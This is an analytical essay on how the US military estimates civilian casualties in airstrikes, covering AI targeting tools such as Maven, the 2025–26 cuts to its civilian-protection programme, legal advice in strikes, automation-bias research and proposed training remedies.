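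Both alerts would address known failures. In Kabul in 2021, a child was visible on video two minutes before the launch. In Mosul, a Dutch aircraft attacked on an estimate that was seven weeks old, while two families were moving out. But neither would have helped much at al-Jadida, where the families were already indoors and bad weather had kept drones away.

A good test would run the alerts on video of past strikes where investigators later established who was there. Researchers should count false alarms as well as successes, because a crew that gets ten false alarms for every real one will soon ignore every alert. The US Air Force tested an AI tool for dynamic targeting in Nevada in June 2025, but the test's stated aims were to reduce the mental load on staff and speed up the process, and meeting those aims wouldn't show whether the tool protects civilians.

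AI could also help with information that analysts rarely have time to read. Palantir's engineers told Air & Space Forces Magazine that no-strike lists can be out of date, and that software could search aid workers' reports, recent photographs and social media for signs of civilians. Lauren Spink, of the Center for Civilians in Conflict, suggests using AI to model how weapons would damage critical infrastructure. This could help staff forecast the later harm that the casualty figure in American estimates leaves out.

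David Deptula, the retired Air Force general who objected to a casualty limit of zero, welcomes such tools. Planners told him in 2015 that getting a target in Syria approved could take more than 45 days. A faster check could save some of that time without reducing the care taken. But he wouldn't use these tools to stop a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, where he expects thousands or even tens of thousands of targets a day. He thinks senior commanders in such a war would be in bunkers far from civilians. An unnamed defence official disagrees, saying that relying on speed puts civilians at much higher risk. If the official is right, commanders might not use the tools in the war where civilians would need them most.

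Turse (2026) reports in *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* that the Pentagon has cut key civilian protection staff, scrapped a records database and developed an AI assistant to speed up the work. The assistant may help a small office read more reports, but checking whether AI has reduced harm requires good records and people who know how to interpret them.

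### Questions for Congress

The US Congress could demand some of the missing information. The Pentagon's budget request for 2027 includes $2.3 billion for Maven and a related battle-management network, and lawmakers could make part of the money conditional on disclosure. They also control the future of the Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, which Congress required by law and the Trump administration has tried to close.

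At a hearing in Washington in September 2026, critics warned that AI targeting may move faster than people can authenticate targets (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). In November, *Questions for Congress* (Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn, 2026) proposed questions for defence officials about AI targeting and the protections against civilian harm.

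Officials could usefully disclose whether Maven calculates the estimate or only displays it, whether each strike file records which AI tools staff used, how long approvers spend on a target, and how often they refuse one. As with Donald Rumsfeld's approvals in 2003, a low refusal rate might only mean that staff had already dropped the weak cases.

Rules on fully autonomous weapons wouldn't answer these questions. The Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to drop contract terms restricting the use of Claude in such weapons. In November 2026, countries at a UN conference were deciding whether to start negotiating a treaty on autonomous weapons. But the UN definition covers only systems that both select and strike a target, according to Bot Mutiny. Target identification systems such as Maven would fall outside it, even if the person approving each strike had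 only a minute to decide.

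## Did estimation make commanders more restrained?

An estimate of eight casualties gives a commander a more specific reason to hesitate than a general order to be careful does. Planners get the estimate while they can still change the bomb, the fuze or the time of the strike. Rules can require someone more senior to make the decision, depending on the estimate, and the worksheet records the options.

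In *Guest Post*, written for the website Lawfare, Pepperdine University law professor Gregory McNeal defends the American method on similar grounds. He was summarising his article *The U.S. Practice of Collateral Damage Estimation and Mitigation* and answering critics who compared drone strikes to a video game. He imagines a 1,000-pound bomb that planners expect to kill everyone in two rooms of a building and nobody in a third. If civilians are in the second room, planners can switch to a 500-pound bomb or explode the bomb in the far corner of the first room. He adds that Air Force leaders back pilots who return without dropping their bombs, even against a ground commander's orders.

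McNeal reports that civilian casualties occurred in less than 1 per cent of US Central Command's pre-planned operations that followed the method. He attributes 70 per cent of those incidents to misidentified targets, 22 per cent to malfunctioning weapons, and 8 per cent to commanders who knowingly accepted the harm as proportionate. At those rates, fewer than 100 in 10,000 operations would cause civilian casualties, and in fewer than eight would a commander have expected them and gone ahead.

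These figures would be a strong defence if outsiders could check them. McNeal lists the article's general sources, including interviews and documents released in court cases, but the post doesn't name the records behind the percentages. The coalition's admitted rate for Iraq in the later war against Islamic State was also below 1 per cent, and Khan and Gopal's site visits suggest that it was far too low. The three causes also add up to 100 per cent, but none of them covers a strike in which the target was correct and the bomb worked, but nobody had noticed the family next door. Either there were no such strikes, which is hard to believe, or someone counted them under another cause.

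Even at face value, the figures show only a limited role for the estimate. In 92 per cent of the incidents the target was wrong or the weapon failed, and the method assumes that neither will happen. The low overall rate also doesn't show how many civilians the same strikes would have harmed without an estimate. Three wars offer some evidence on that, though several other things changed in each war too.

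### Iraq in 2003

After the invasion, Human Rights Watch found that pre-planned strikes on government buildings had caused few civilian casualties, even in crowded districts. At the Baghdad fairgrounds, which Iraqi intelligence had occupied, nine 2,000-pound bombs landed about 90 metres from a maternity hospital. They killed one person in the street and injured about 25, mostly with flying glass. The angle of attack and apparently delayed fuzes kept most of the blast away from the hospital. In Basra and al-Nasiriyya, US forces destroyed security headquarters with little or no damage to nearby prisons.

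The investigators describe a "stark contrast" with the attacks on Iraqi leaders. In the strike on Saddam Hussein in Baghdad's al-Mansur district, a bomber flattened the area 45 minutes after intelligence had placed him there. According to Human Rights Watch, the tip reportedly came from a satellite phone that could be located only to within 100 metres. The bombs had a published accuracy of 13 metres. Combining the two errors as the makers of the US tables do gives √(100² + 13²), or about 101 metres. This total is rough because the two figures don't measure accuracy in quite the same way. Almost all the uncertainty came from locating the phone, so a more accurate bomb would hardly have helped.

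Estimation may not explain why the first group of strikes killed fewer civilians than the second. A Central Command official said that staff estimated the harm from sudden targets too, only "very quickly". The planned strikes also differed in other ways. Analysts had studied those targets for months, and most were compounds that ordinary Iraqis couldn't enter. The United States had also avoided power plants and bridges, and used only precision-guided weapons on the planned targets. Bombing an empty palace behind a high wall could have harmed few people even if nobody had filled out an estimation worksheet.

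Estimation probably helped most at places like the fairgrounds, where planners had to choose an angle and a fuze. It's less clear that it made commanders refuse attacks. Human Rights Watch thinks the estimate for the Basra attack on General al-Majid allowed for heavy civilian harm, and that commanders may have approved it because they valued him so highly as a target. The attacks on leaders kept failing and killing civilians, yet nobody stopped them during the main fighting.

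The good record of the planned strikes also leaves out some harm. Attacks on two electrical facilities cut power to al-Nasiriyya for thirty days. The city's hospital director said that nobody died directly from the power loss, but that contaminated water caused diarrhoeal infections. An estimate of zero casualties for those strikes could have been correct under the method's rules.

### Afghanistan and the orders of 2009

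The Afghan war offers better evidence that US forces can reduce civilian harm, although collateral damage estimation was only part of the reason harm fell. When General Dan McNeill led the NATO force there, nobody was counting civilian casualties, and he asked his subordinates for figures. InterAction's *Defense Department Releases First-Ever Policy on Civilian Harm Mitigation* reports that changes based on such data cut civilian deaths from airstrikes by 70 per cent within two years. According to Garamone's *DOD Issues Civilian Harm Mitigation, Response Instruction*, General Stanley McChrystal, who took command in 2009, made protecting the population a paramount objective.

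From at least June 2009, McNeal writes, aircraft could attack only in pre-planned operations, in self-defence, or to help troops in an emergency. One special operations task force had noticed that strikes in support of ground troops were more likely to harm civilians when they hit walled compounds. Its commander restricted air power against compounds, and the number of incidents fell dramatically. A later directive extended the restriction to the whole NATO force.

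That order was based on past incidents rather than a better forecast. Someone had counted the incidents, seen what they had in common, and told troops to stop doing it in most circumstances. Other orders required an estimate. McNeal reports that in Iraq around 2005, a pre-planned strike expected to cause 30 or more civilian casualties needed approval from the Secretary of Defense or higher. In Afghanistan around 2010, one expected casualty was enough to require that approval, though some reports suggest that the head of Central Command later received this authority. The extra restraint came from the order, but staff needed some way of forecasting casualties to obey it.

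The 70 per cent fall doesn't show how much each change contributed. Suppose the new orders halved the number of strikes, and better planning cut the deaths per strike by 40 per cent. Deaths would fall to 30 per cent of the old level (0.5 × 0.6), which is a 70 per cent fall. The fall could also have come entirely from fewer strikes, or partly from drones that watched compounds for longer.

CNA's *Preparing for Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response in Large-Scale Combat Operations* (2024) concludes that US forces found ways to reduce the civilian toll while staying effective, but used them inconsistently. This counts against the idea that protecting civilians always means losing battles. However, a finding about the whole force can hide cases where restraint hurt the troops, such as a patrol that asked for a bomb on a compound and didn't get one.

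Larry Lewis, a CNA researcher, has studied these questions for the military since the Afghan war. He co-wrote a 2010 Joint Staff study that called for validating the estimation tools with real-world data, and he repeated the call in a 2018 study. According to Defense Daily, one of these studies found that the estimation process had "never been calibrated with real world data". The tools may still have helped in Afghanistan, but nobody could have known how accurate they were.

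### Iraq and Syria after 2014

Civilian harm in the cities was heavy during the campaign against Islamic State, which should have been the most restrained of the three if good tools were enough. Estimation was routine, drones monitored many targets, and some aircraft carried smaller bombs. For the first two years, most strikes also had a casualty cut-off of zero.

The estimates may still have been useful. Cruder bombing might have killed more people, and in Mosul looser orders coincided with city fighting, so their effects are hard to separate. But the al-Jadida strike and the Pentagon's own casualty files suggest that staff often didn't know who was in the building, and a better blast model couldn't have fixed that.

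Margulies writes in *Benchmarks for Reducing Civilian Harm in Armed Conflict* that certain targeting units relied too heavily on claims of self-defence against an imminent threat. This let them sidestep the rules and the deliberate targeting process that senior officials had imposed to limit civilian harm. If a planned strike needs a full estimate and a general's approval, while a strike in self-defence needs neither, stricter rules for planned strikes give units more reason to claim self-defence. Investigators could test for this by checking whether the share of strikes recorded as self-defence rose when the approval rules became stricter.

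Margulies also lists poor access to technology, biased thinking, and weak training and institutions as obstacles to reducing harm. An individual commander can't fix most of these. A planner who uses blurred video because no better feed is available may have taken every feasible precaution, even if the feed is missing only because someone mismanaged the supply chain. Margulies argues that the state already has a legal duty to deal with such problems under the Protocol's requirement of "constant care" to spare civilians.

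### Does a better estimate permit more strikes?

Critics object that an estimate can make a strike look acceptable when the commander would otherwise have refused it. Defenders reply that the real alternative was cruder bombing. Either can be right, depending on what the commander would have done without the tool.

Suppose the only plan for attacking a command post would cause eight casualties, then better software finds an angle that would cause two, and the commander approves it. The software spares six people if the commander would have attacked anyway, but adds two casualties if the commander would have refused the original plan. Across many such cases, the software reduces total casualties only if commanders would have carried out the original plan more than a quarter of the time, because at exactly a quarter, the original plan would also average two casualties per case.

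Defenders have the better argument about Baghdad in 2003, because the United States was going to bomb the city with or without good software. Critics can point to the period after the Al Firdos bombing in 1991, when Washington put downtown targets off limits and the alternative was not bombing them at all. The fairgrounds strike could support either side. Planners took care in dropping nine large bombs near a hospital, but if they had had only a circle on a map, they might have left the fairgrounds alone.

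It is unclear whether smaller weapons reduced total harm to civilians. In 2003 a Central Command official told Human Rights Watch that the military needed smaller munitions to reduce collateral damage. In 2015 Dutch crews had a 250-pound bomb, and the share of their weapons used in towns rose sharply. Each bomb was probably less dangerous to people nearby than a larger one in the same place. But the total harm also depends on how many of those attacks would not have happened without the smaller bomb, and nobody has published the list of strikes commanders turned down.

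### The action plan of 2022

By 2022 the Pentagon had accepted that a good estimate wasn't enough. Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin approved the Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response Action Plan that August. CERL (2025), a University of Pennsylvania centre on ethics and the rule of law, traces the programme to a review that Defense Secretary James Mattis ordered in the first Trump administration.

The DoD Inspector General (2026), the Pentagon's internal watchdog, counts 133 actions under 11 objectives in the plan. Many dealt with problems that the estimate assumes are absent. The plan called for red teams to challenge the prevailing view, for example by asking whether the command post might be a family home. Commands would train people to notice their own biases, and intelligence staff would study the civilians around a target as well as the enemy. A new data platform would record incidents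 in a standard form, which might have supplied some of the real-world data that Lewis had asked for.

Two instructions turned much of the plan into standing policy. The Pentagon issued DoDI 3000.17 in December 2023, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff issued theirs in July 2024. The Lieber Institute's *The New U.S. Department of Defense Instruction on Civilian Harm Mitigation* predicted that the Pentagon's instruction would ensure that the work "endure[s]".

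The programme had weaknesses before anyone tried to close it. According to the DoD Inspector General, the steering committee didn't assign offices to lead each action until December 2024, and testers had found the data platform unusable. The Joint Chiefs' instruction set no minimum standards for assessing civilian harm, such as a list of questions to answer. The Joint Staff also never defined how certain a commander must be before treating a target as positively identified. The Pentagon rejected a recommendation from Congress's audit office to set performance goals that would show whether the plan was working.

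### What happened in 2025 and 2026

In early 2025 the new defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, asked senior commanders whether to cut the civilian-protection programme by 65 per cent, shrink it to a small office in Washington or eliminate it. Defense One's *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway* (2026), a ProPublica investigation, reports that nine commanders chose the smallest cut and two rejected all three options. Central Command warned that cuts would increase the risk of misidentifying targets.

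The Army's civilian leadership disagreed and called the programme redundant. That argument has some force if the existing procedures already prevent most avoidable harm. But McNeal, whose figures are about as favourable to those procedures as any, attributes 70 per cent of incidents to misidentification, the problem the red teams were meant to address.

Hegseth cut the programme from just under 200 people to about two dozen, some of them part-time. Central Command had said it needed at least nine of its 16 specialists, but by the start of the war with Iran it had one. The Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, which trained staff and collected lessons, shrank from 40 people to nine during 2025.

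The Inspector General found that, as of April 2026, Hegseth had not announced a decision on the proposals to change the programme. But the steering committee had already stopped meeting, the Army had stopped paying for the data platform and red team instructors, and commands had reassigned their staff or stopped investing in work that might soon be abolished. Few people remained to carry out DoDI 3000.17, although it still applied.

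*The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) reports that the administration also let lower-ranking officers authorise lethal force and widened the categories of targets. More than a dozen current and former national security staff described these and related changes.

Civilian deaths followed the cuts, but it is hard to show that the cuts caused them. An air campaign in Yemen in spring 2025 killed 153 civilians and wounded 243, by the Pentagon's count, and two strikes caused most of the deaths. CBS News' *U.S. military operations killed 153 civilians last year, Pentagon says* (2026) gives the same death toll for all US operations in 2025, excluding the strikes on boats in the Caribbean and Pacific. If both are right, none of the other operations it covers killed a civilian that year, which seems unlikely given how much civilian harm the military has missed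 before.

Thompson, Beckerle and Moffett argue in *From Promise to Peril* (2026) that the reversal contributed to more civilian casualties. They may well be right, and Central Command had predicted something similar. But the Yemen campaign began only weeks after the first proposals to cut the programme, and new wars would have increased civilian casualties even if the programme had been fully staffed. According to early reports, outdated intelligence led to the school strike in Minab. A red team might have caught the error, but nobody has shown that one would have reviewed that target.

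### Restraint that a secretary can withdraw

Strict and permissive commanders can use the estimation method equally well. The method outlasted the programme that was supposed to correct for what it misses. In 2026 the Joint Targeting School was still teaching analysts to use the radius tables and the casualty formula, but the Army had stopped funding the instructors who taught people to question a target.

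The law of war stays the same under a new defence secretary, but it leaves wide room for judgment. US statutes are more specific, requiring the Pentagon to have a policy on civilian casualties and to operate the Center. The DoD Inspector General warned in May 2026 that the Pentagon "may not comply" with its own policy. Just Security's *Congress Can Act Now on U.S. DoD Inspector's Report* calls these violations in its heading, which goes further than the Inspector General did.

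Elbridge Colby, the under secretary for policy, had replied that the Center met the legal requirement because it still operated with full-time staff. On that reading, a staff of nine is enough to satisfy the law. The Inspector General disagreed because the law also assigns the Center specific tasks.

Margulies had suggested borrowing safeguards from ordinary administrative law. Before changing a policy, officials would assess its effect on civilians, give reasons and invite comments from inside and outside the government. Hegseth could still have cut the programme under such rules, but he would have had to explain publicly why he was overruling every commander he had asked.

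In April 2026 Colby proposed restoring 70 full-time posts, about 35 per cent of the original number, and moving the Center from the Army to the Joint Staff. The same commanders supported the idea, and in late August officials still expected a partial revival. But in September a multinational group on civilian harm that the United States had co-founded met at NATO headquarters without an American delegation (Allam and Rose, 2026, *US absent as western powers meet on wartime protections for civilians*). Even if the 70 posts return, a later secretary could cut them just as quickly unless Congress sets a minimum staff or budget.

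## What is left for commanders and legal advisers to judge

Someone must still approve each strike, regardless of who runs the Pentagon or how many specialists it employs. Suppose a commander is briefed at a command post at eleven at night, with the legal adviser on the telephone. The analyst reports a result of "CDE 5 Low" for one guided bomb with a delayed fuze, with an estimated eight casualties by night or three by day. The commander could approve the strike in ten seconds, but the estimate leaves six decisions open.

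### Six decisions in one briefing

The commander has to decide whether the building is a command post, because the analyst only checked that someone else had identified it as one. It helps to ask what the staff would expect to see if it were a family home. Suppose the main evidence is that men keep opening a gate, as analysts saw at Basim Razzo's house in Mosul. If they would see that at nine in ten command posts and eight in ten homes, it raises an even chance that the building is a command post to only 53 per cent. If three entries in the file all come from one informant, or nobody has written down an innocent explanation for the evidence, the staff probably skipped this step.

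Marc Garlasco, who used Bugsplat at the Pentagon in 2003, watched the Basra strike on General al-Majid live on drone video and cheered when the bomb hit, according to Mother Jones' *The U.S. Military's Assassination Problem*. He then visited the site for Human Rights Watch, and witnesses told him they had never seen al-Majid there.

The commander next judges whether the inputs fit this street tonight. The commander can ask when someone last looked at the apartment block, whether they could have seen anyone indoors, and which assumption would change the figure most if it were wrong. In this case, that assumption is the distance from the aimpoint to the block. If nobody in the room knows whether the number of residents came from a table or from observation, nobody has checked it. Information about the target also goes out of date. A 2006 strike in Pakistan aimed at Ayman al-Zawahiri, al-Qaeda's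 deputy leader, killed 18 civilians, and later intelligence indicated that he had left two hours earlier.

Whether the strike can wait depends on what the enemy will do in the meantime. If the post is directing an attack at dawn, waiting until ten in the morning could get soldiers killed. If the only reason to strike now is that an aircraft is free, the commander should ask when the next one will be available. If the log gives no reason for the timing, that is a sign that nobody considered it.

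The commander also needs to know the strike's expected military advantage, including what the enemy would soon be unable to do. A label such as "command post" doesn't provide this. The advantage is harder to judge for some targets. Platform's *Law and Urban Warfare* reports that the casualty cut-off was 50 when US forces considered bombing a bank where Islamic State kept large amounts of cash. A legal adviser would want to know whether losing the money would soon leave fighters unpaid or unarmed, or would only make the group poorer. If the file describes a target but doesn't forecast what its loss would change, the staff haven't established the military advantage.

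To decide whether the harm is excessive, a commander can ask whether the strike should still go ahead at sixteen casualties, or at forty. A commander who would approve it at any number isn't weighing the harm against the military advantage. If the commander would stop at sixteen, they should be able to explain why that would be excessive when eight is not. Other officers may well draw the line elsewhere, as the surveys found, but they should have reasons too. If the only recorded reason is that the result was "low", the commander has probably just checked who had authority to approve the strike.

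Finally, a commander may refuse a lawful strike, because the law permits attacks that pass its tests but doesn't require them. The commander may refuse because residents of the block are passing information to friendly troops, or because eight people seem too many to hurt for this target. *Book Review*, from the Oslo peace research institute PRIO, describes a concern that relying on the law to judge operations has displaced other ways of assessing the harm. If the discussion ended as soon as the lawyer had no objection, nobody decided whether a lawful strike should go ahead.

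### "No legal objection"

One real airstrike needed only those three words for its final approval, according to *In good faith* (Jones, 2021). Craig Jones, a geographer at Newcastle University, interviewed more than 60 legal advisers, commanders and other people with targeting experience, mostly American and Israeli, for his book *The War Lawyers*. His interviews are the best public evidence on how legal advice works in real strikes.

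Formally, lawyers advise and commanders decide. But the Lieber Institute's *Legal Advice in Modern Aerial Warfare* reports that advisers from two countries said commanders kept asking them "can we go ahead?" A lawyer who answers yes may mean only that the strike is lawful, while the commander takes it as a recommendation. One senior Air Force lawyer felt "more like a chaplain than a lawyer" because commanders came to him for absolution. In such a conversation, the lawyer and the commander can each believe that the other made the moral decision.

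Jones (2021) reports in *Almost divine power* that commanders often tell lawyers to "stay in their lane" when they don't like the advice. In one Afghan case, a lawyer told a commander that nobody had positively identified a convoy and that children were present. The commander attacked anyway, and the people in the vehicles turned out to be civilians. A better estimate or clearer legal advice would probably not have changed that decision.

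Time pressure limits what a lawyer can say. At a special operations headquarters in Baghdad, everyone who had to approve a strike held a table tennis paddle, red on one side and green on the other. When all the paddles were green, the commander authorised the attack. "Sometimes it took seconds," an official recalled. The paddles showed objections quickly, but a lawyer who thought the strike was lawful only if the house was empty could not express that condition with one.

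Some strikes get no legal advice. Jones (2022), in *Legal advice and United States aerial targeting operations*, argues that lawyers are involved less widely than some accounts suggest, and that their involvement depends heavily on whether the strike is planned. About 85 per cent of targets in the campaign against Islamic State were dynamic rather than planned. Lawyers said they were confident in the intelligence on planned targets but often acknowledged serious gaps for dynamic ones. At the air operations centre in Qatar, the Americans moved the lawyers' sleeping quarters closer to the operations floor so the lawyers could reach it within minutes.

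A lawyer's presence doesn't necessarily mean more restraint either. In *Inside the Kill Chain* (Levin and Jones, 2024), Jones explains that after Vietnam many American commanders saw international law as an obstacle. Military lawyers set out to teach them what the law allowed as well as what it forbade. Doing so is part of their job, since a commander who wrongly believes a strike is illegal may put soldiers at risk needlessly. But it means that the number of lawyers involved is a poor measure of how carefully anyone considered the civilians.

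The interviews show that these things happen but not how often, because Jones could speak only to people who agreed to talk, often about events years earlier. They also cover time and personalities more than software.

### Do the tools wear judgment away?

Critics go further and argue that the tools gradually damage the ability to judge. Dorsey (2025), in *Proportionality under Pressure*, warns that AI decision-support systems may reduce proportionality to a computation and weaken commanders' ability to reason in context. She sees AI as the next step in a longer trend towards relying on numbers in warfare, which includes casualty cut-offs. Part of the problem is cognitive offloading, in which a person lets a tool do thinking they used to do themselves. This may lead to deskilling, the loss of ability through lack of practice.

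The political theorist Elke Schwarz argues that seeing war in scientific and technological terms makes killing look like a technical problem and gives people a false sense of moral certainty. In *Accountability for Killing*, the political scientist Neta Crawford traces many civilian deaths to an organisation's rules and routines, and holds the organisation responsible as well as individuals. In the apartment block case, the analyst would have used the right table, the lawyer would have stated the law correctly and the commander would have stayed within the rules, yet eight people could be dead or injured without anyone having decided that the command post was worth that harm.

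For the tools to cause more civilian harm by deskilling commanders, several things have to be true, and each needs its own evidence:

| Claim | Evidence that would support it | Evidence available |
|---|---|---|
| Commanders trust the figure more than they should | Officers' decisions on the same file with accurate and inaccurate estimates | An experiment with cadets on a simpler task |
| They then think less about the rest of the decision | Questions they ask about advantage and timing, with and without an estimate | Interviews and anecdotes |
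| With less practice, their judgment gets worse | Repeated tests of the same officers, without the tools, over several years | Expert opinion, and studies from medicine |
| Worse judgment harms more civilians | Outcomes of similar strikes under commanders who did well or badly on such tests | Apparently none |

The most direct statement about commanders' skills comes from the legal scholar Camilla Cooper, whom Blank quotes in *The Law of Armed Conflict*. Cooper writes that detailed rules on collateral damage estimation, with fixed approval levels, have "replaced the proportionality analysis for so long" that many commanders lack the training to do it. She may be right, but this is expert opinion without measurements to support it. She also blames the approval rules at least as much as the tools. Commanders who lack the training may never have had the skill, and nobody seems to have tested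 how well commanders judged proportionality before those rules came in. If they never learned, taking the estimate away now would force them to judge proportionality without the skill to do it.

### An experiment with cadets

The best experiment on whether soldiers trust machines too much tested how people identify aircraft, rather than how they judge airstrikes. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 members of the public from nine countries, all aged 25 or under and with some university education. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. In most rounds they then received advice, which they were told came from an AI or a human analyst. The advice was sometimes wrong, and participants could change their answer.

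The researchers were looking for automation bias, the tendency to rely on automated advice more than it deserves. In the easier rounds, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 per cent of all trials, including those in which the AI was right, compared with 9.0 per cent for the public. In trials where the AI was wrong, the rates were about 8 per cent for cadets and 18 per cent for the public, after adjusting for differences between the groups.

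The paper also reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of trials. That figure is probably misleading, because the number of trials suggests that it includes people who already had the right answer and kept it, which isn't a rejection. The paper acknowledges that it can't always distinguish distrust of the AI from confidence in one's own answer.

Cadets changed their answer nearly twice as often when told that the adviser had been extensively tested as when told that it was still in testing. Whether the adviser was an AI or a human made little difference. If officers who approve strikes react the same way, calling an estimate "conservative" could affect them more than knowing it came from a computer.

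These results are mildly reassuring because the cadets seem less gullible than critics might fear. But the study can't show that military training made the difference, because fewer than half of the invited cadets took part and the public had answered the same questions three years earlier. More importantly, the aircraft task had a correct answer that participants could check against a guide, while a commander deciding whether eight casualties are too many has no such guide.

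The experiment also covered only mistakes that people make by following bad advice. It couldn't test mistakes of omission, in which people do nothing because no warning appears, and these are more worrying here. At al-Jadida nobody reported civilians on the lower floors, so the commander had no incorrect warning to reject. Kahn and colleagues also cite a review of research in which people made more errors with a tool that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied, so commanders may be least likely to question an estimate after a long run of estimates that seemed fine.

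### What medicine and a warship can teach

Evidence that people lose a skill after using AI comes mainly from medicine. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied doctors in Poland who had begun using AI to spot growths during colonoscopies. Before the AI was introduced, the doctors found a precancerous growth in about 28 per cent of examinations. Afterwards, they found one in about 22 per cent of the examinations they did without it. Other changes in the clinics could explain some of the drop. The study tested perception, so it is more relevant to an analyst who has to notice that someone lives in a shed than to a commander who has to make a value judgment about whether harm is excessive.

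Distrusting a tool can be just as dangerous. In 1988 the crew of the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people on board. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification. This is a single case, but unlike the cadets' exercise it involved a real decision to fire, and it shows why remedies shouldn't simply encourage commanders to overrule the software.

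No published study appears to have compared the judgments of officers who approve real strikes with and without a collateral damage estimate. Until one does, over-reliance on the estimate is a plausible risk, and deskilling is a hypothesis with little direct evidence.

### The case for the tools

Defenders of the American method can reasonably reply that a commander who bases a decision on the figure alone, as critics fear, is misusing the method, because its rules already forbid this. The Joint Chiefs of Staff warn that the values aren't "ground truth" and expect commanders to use "sound judgment".

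That is true, but the warning is in an instruction of well over a hundred pages and the commander receives a one-line result, so the warning helps only if somebody repeats it in the briefing.

The other reply is that a structured estimate gives commanders more time to ask what the command post is worth, because they don't have to argue about how far fragments fly. This is probably the best argument for the tools, and it would be easy to check. Observers at an exercise could count how many questions commanders ask about the target's value, with and without a finished estimate. If commanders instead spend the saved time approving the next strike, they will approve strikes faster but won't consider each one more carefully.

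### What might help

The easiest remedy is to brief a range with its assumptions. For the apartment block, the analyst might say, "The estimate is eight if the table is right about how many people live there, but twenty-nine if the corner of the building is a metre closer than we think." Staff already have to brief the assumptions, so they would mostly just need to state them in words that people remember. However, a commander who wants the strike can pick the lower number, so the analyst should also say which figure is more likely and what observation would settle the question.

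Legal advisers could also state the condition their advice depends on, as in "No legal objection, as long as nobody has moved into the ground floor." This takes about four seconds to say, and the commander then knows what the advice assumes and the drone crew knows what to look for.

Recording reasons helps most if the commander writes down the military advantage expected from a strike before seeing the casualty estimate, because the commander then can't raise the advantage to match the harm. This wouldn't stop someone from exaggerating in advance, and troops under fire won't have time for it, but for a planned strike it would take a few minutes. Reviewers could also look for the same sentence copied into dozens of files, which would be a fair sign that people had stopped thinking about their reasons.

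Training could give officers the feedback they seldom get from real strikes. Instructors would hand out old target files as they stood before the attack, and ask for the probability that civilians were inside. They could then score each answer with a standard measure, the Brier score:

score = (probability given − outcome)²

The score is the squared difference between the officer's forecast and the outcome, which is 1 if civilians were there and 0 if they weren't, so lower scores are better. If civilians were there, an officer who had said 5 per cent would score 0.90, and one who had said 40 per cent would score 0.36. One case is too few to judge an officer by, but scores over fifty cases would show who was habitually overconfident. The files would have to include plenty of strikes that harmed nobody, or officers would learn to expect civilian harm every time. This exercise trains only forecasting.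 To train officers to judge whether harm would be excessive, instructors can only ask them to explain their answers and hear how others disagree.

Officers should also practise without the tools, as Blank argues, because a capable enemy will try to jam satellites and networks, and the law will still apply when they fail. The US Army's artillery school has already returned to teaching maps and hand calculation for similar reasons. Blank wants legal training to cover why the rules exist as well as how to apply them, so that commanders can reason from incomplete information. American analysts already learn to make an estimate by hand, but that only teaches them the formula. Commanders would need a different exercise, with a photograph, a description of the street and no casualty figure.

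Such an exercise could also provide some of the missing evidence. Instructors would give every officer the same file, with a note on the fourth page that families from the next street are sheltering in the apartment block. A random half of the officers would also get an estimate of eight casualties that ignores the note. If 60 per cent of officers without the estimate asked about the families, but only 30 per cent of those with it did, the tool would be making officers less likely to check for missing information. About 85 officers would probably be enough to detect a difference that large. No army appears to have published such a test.
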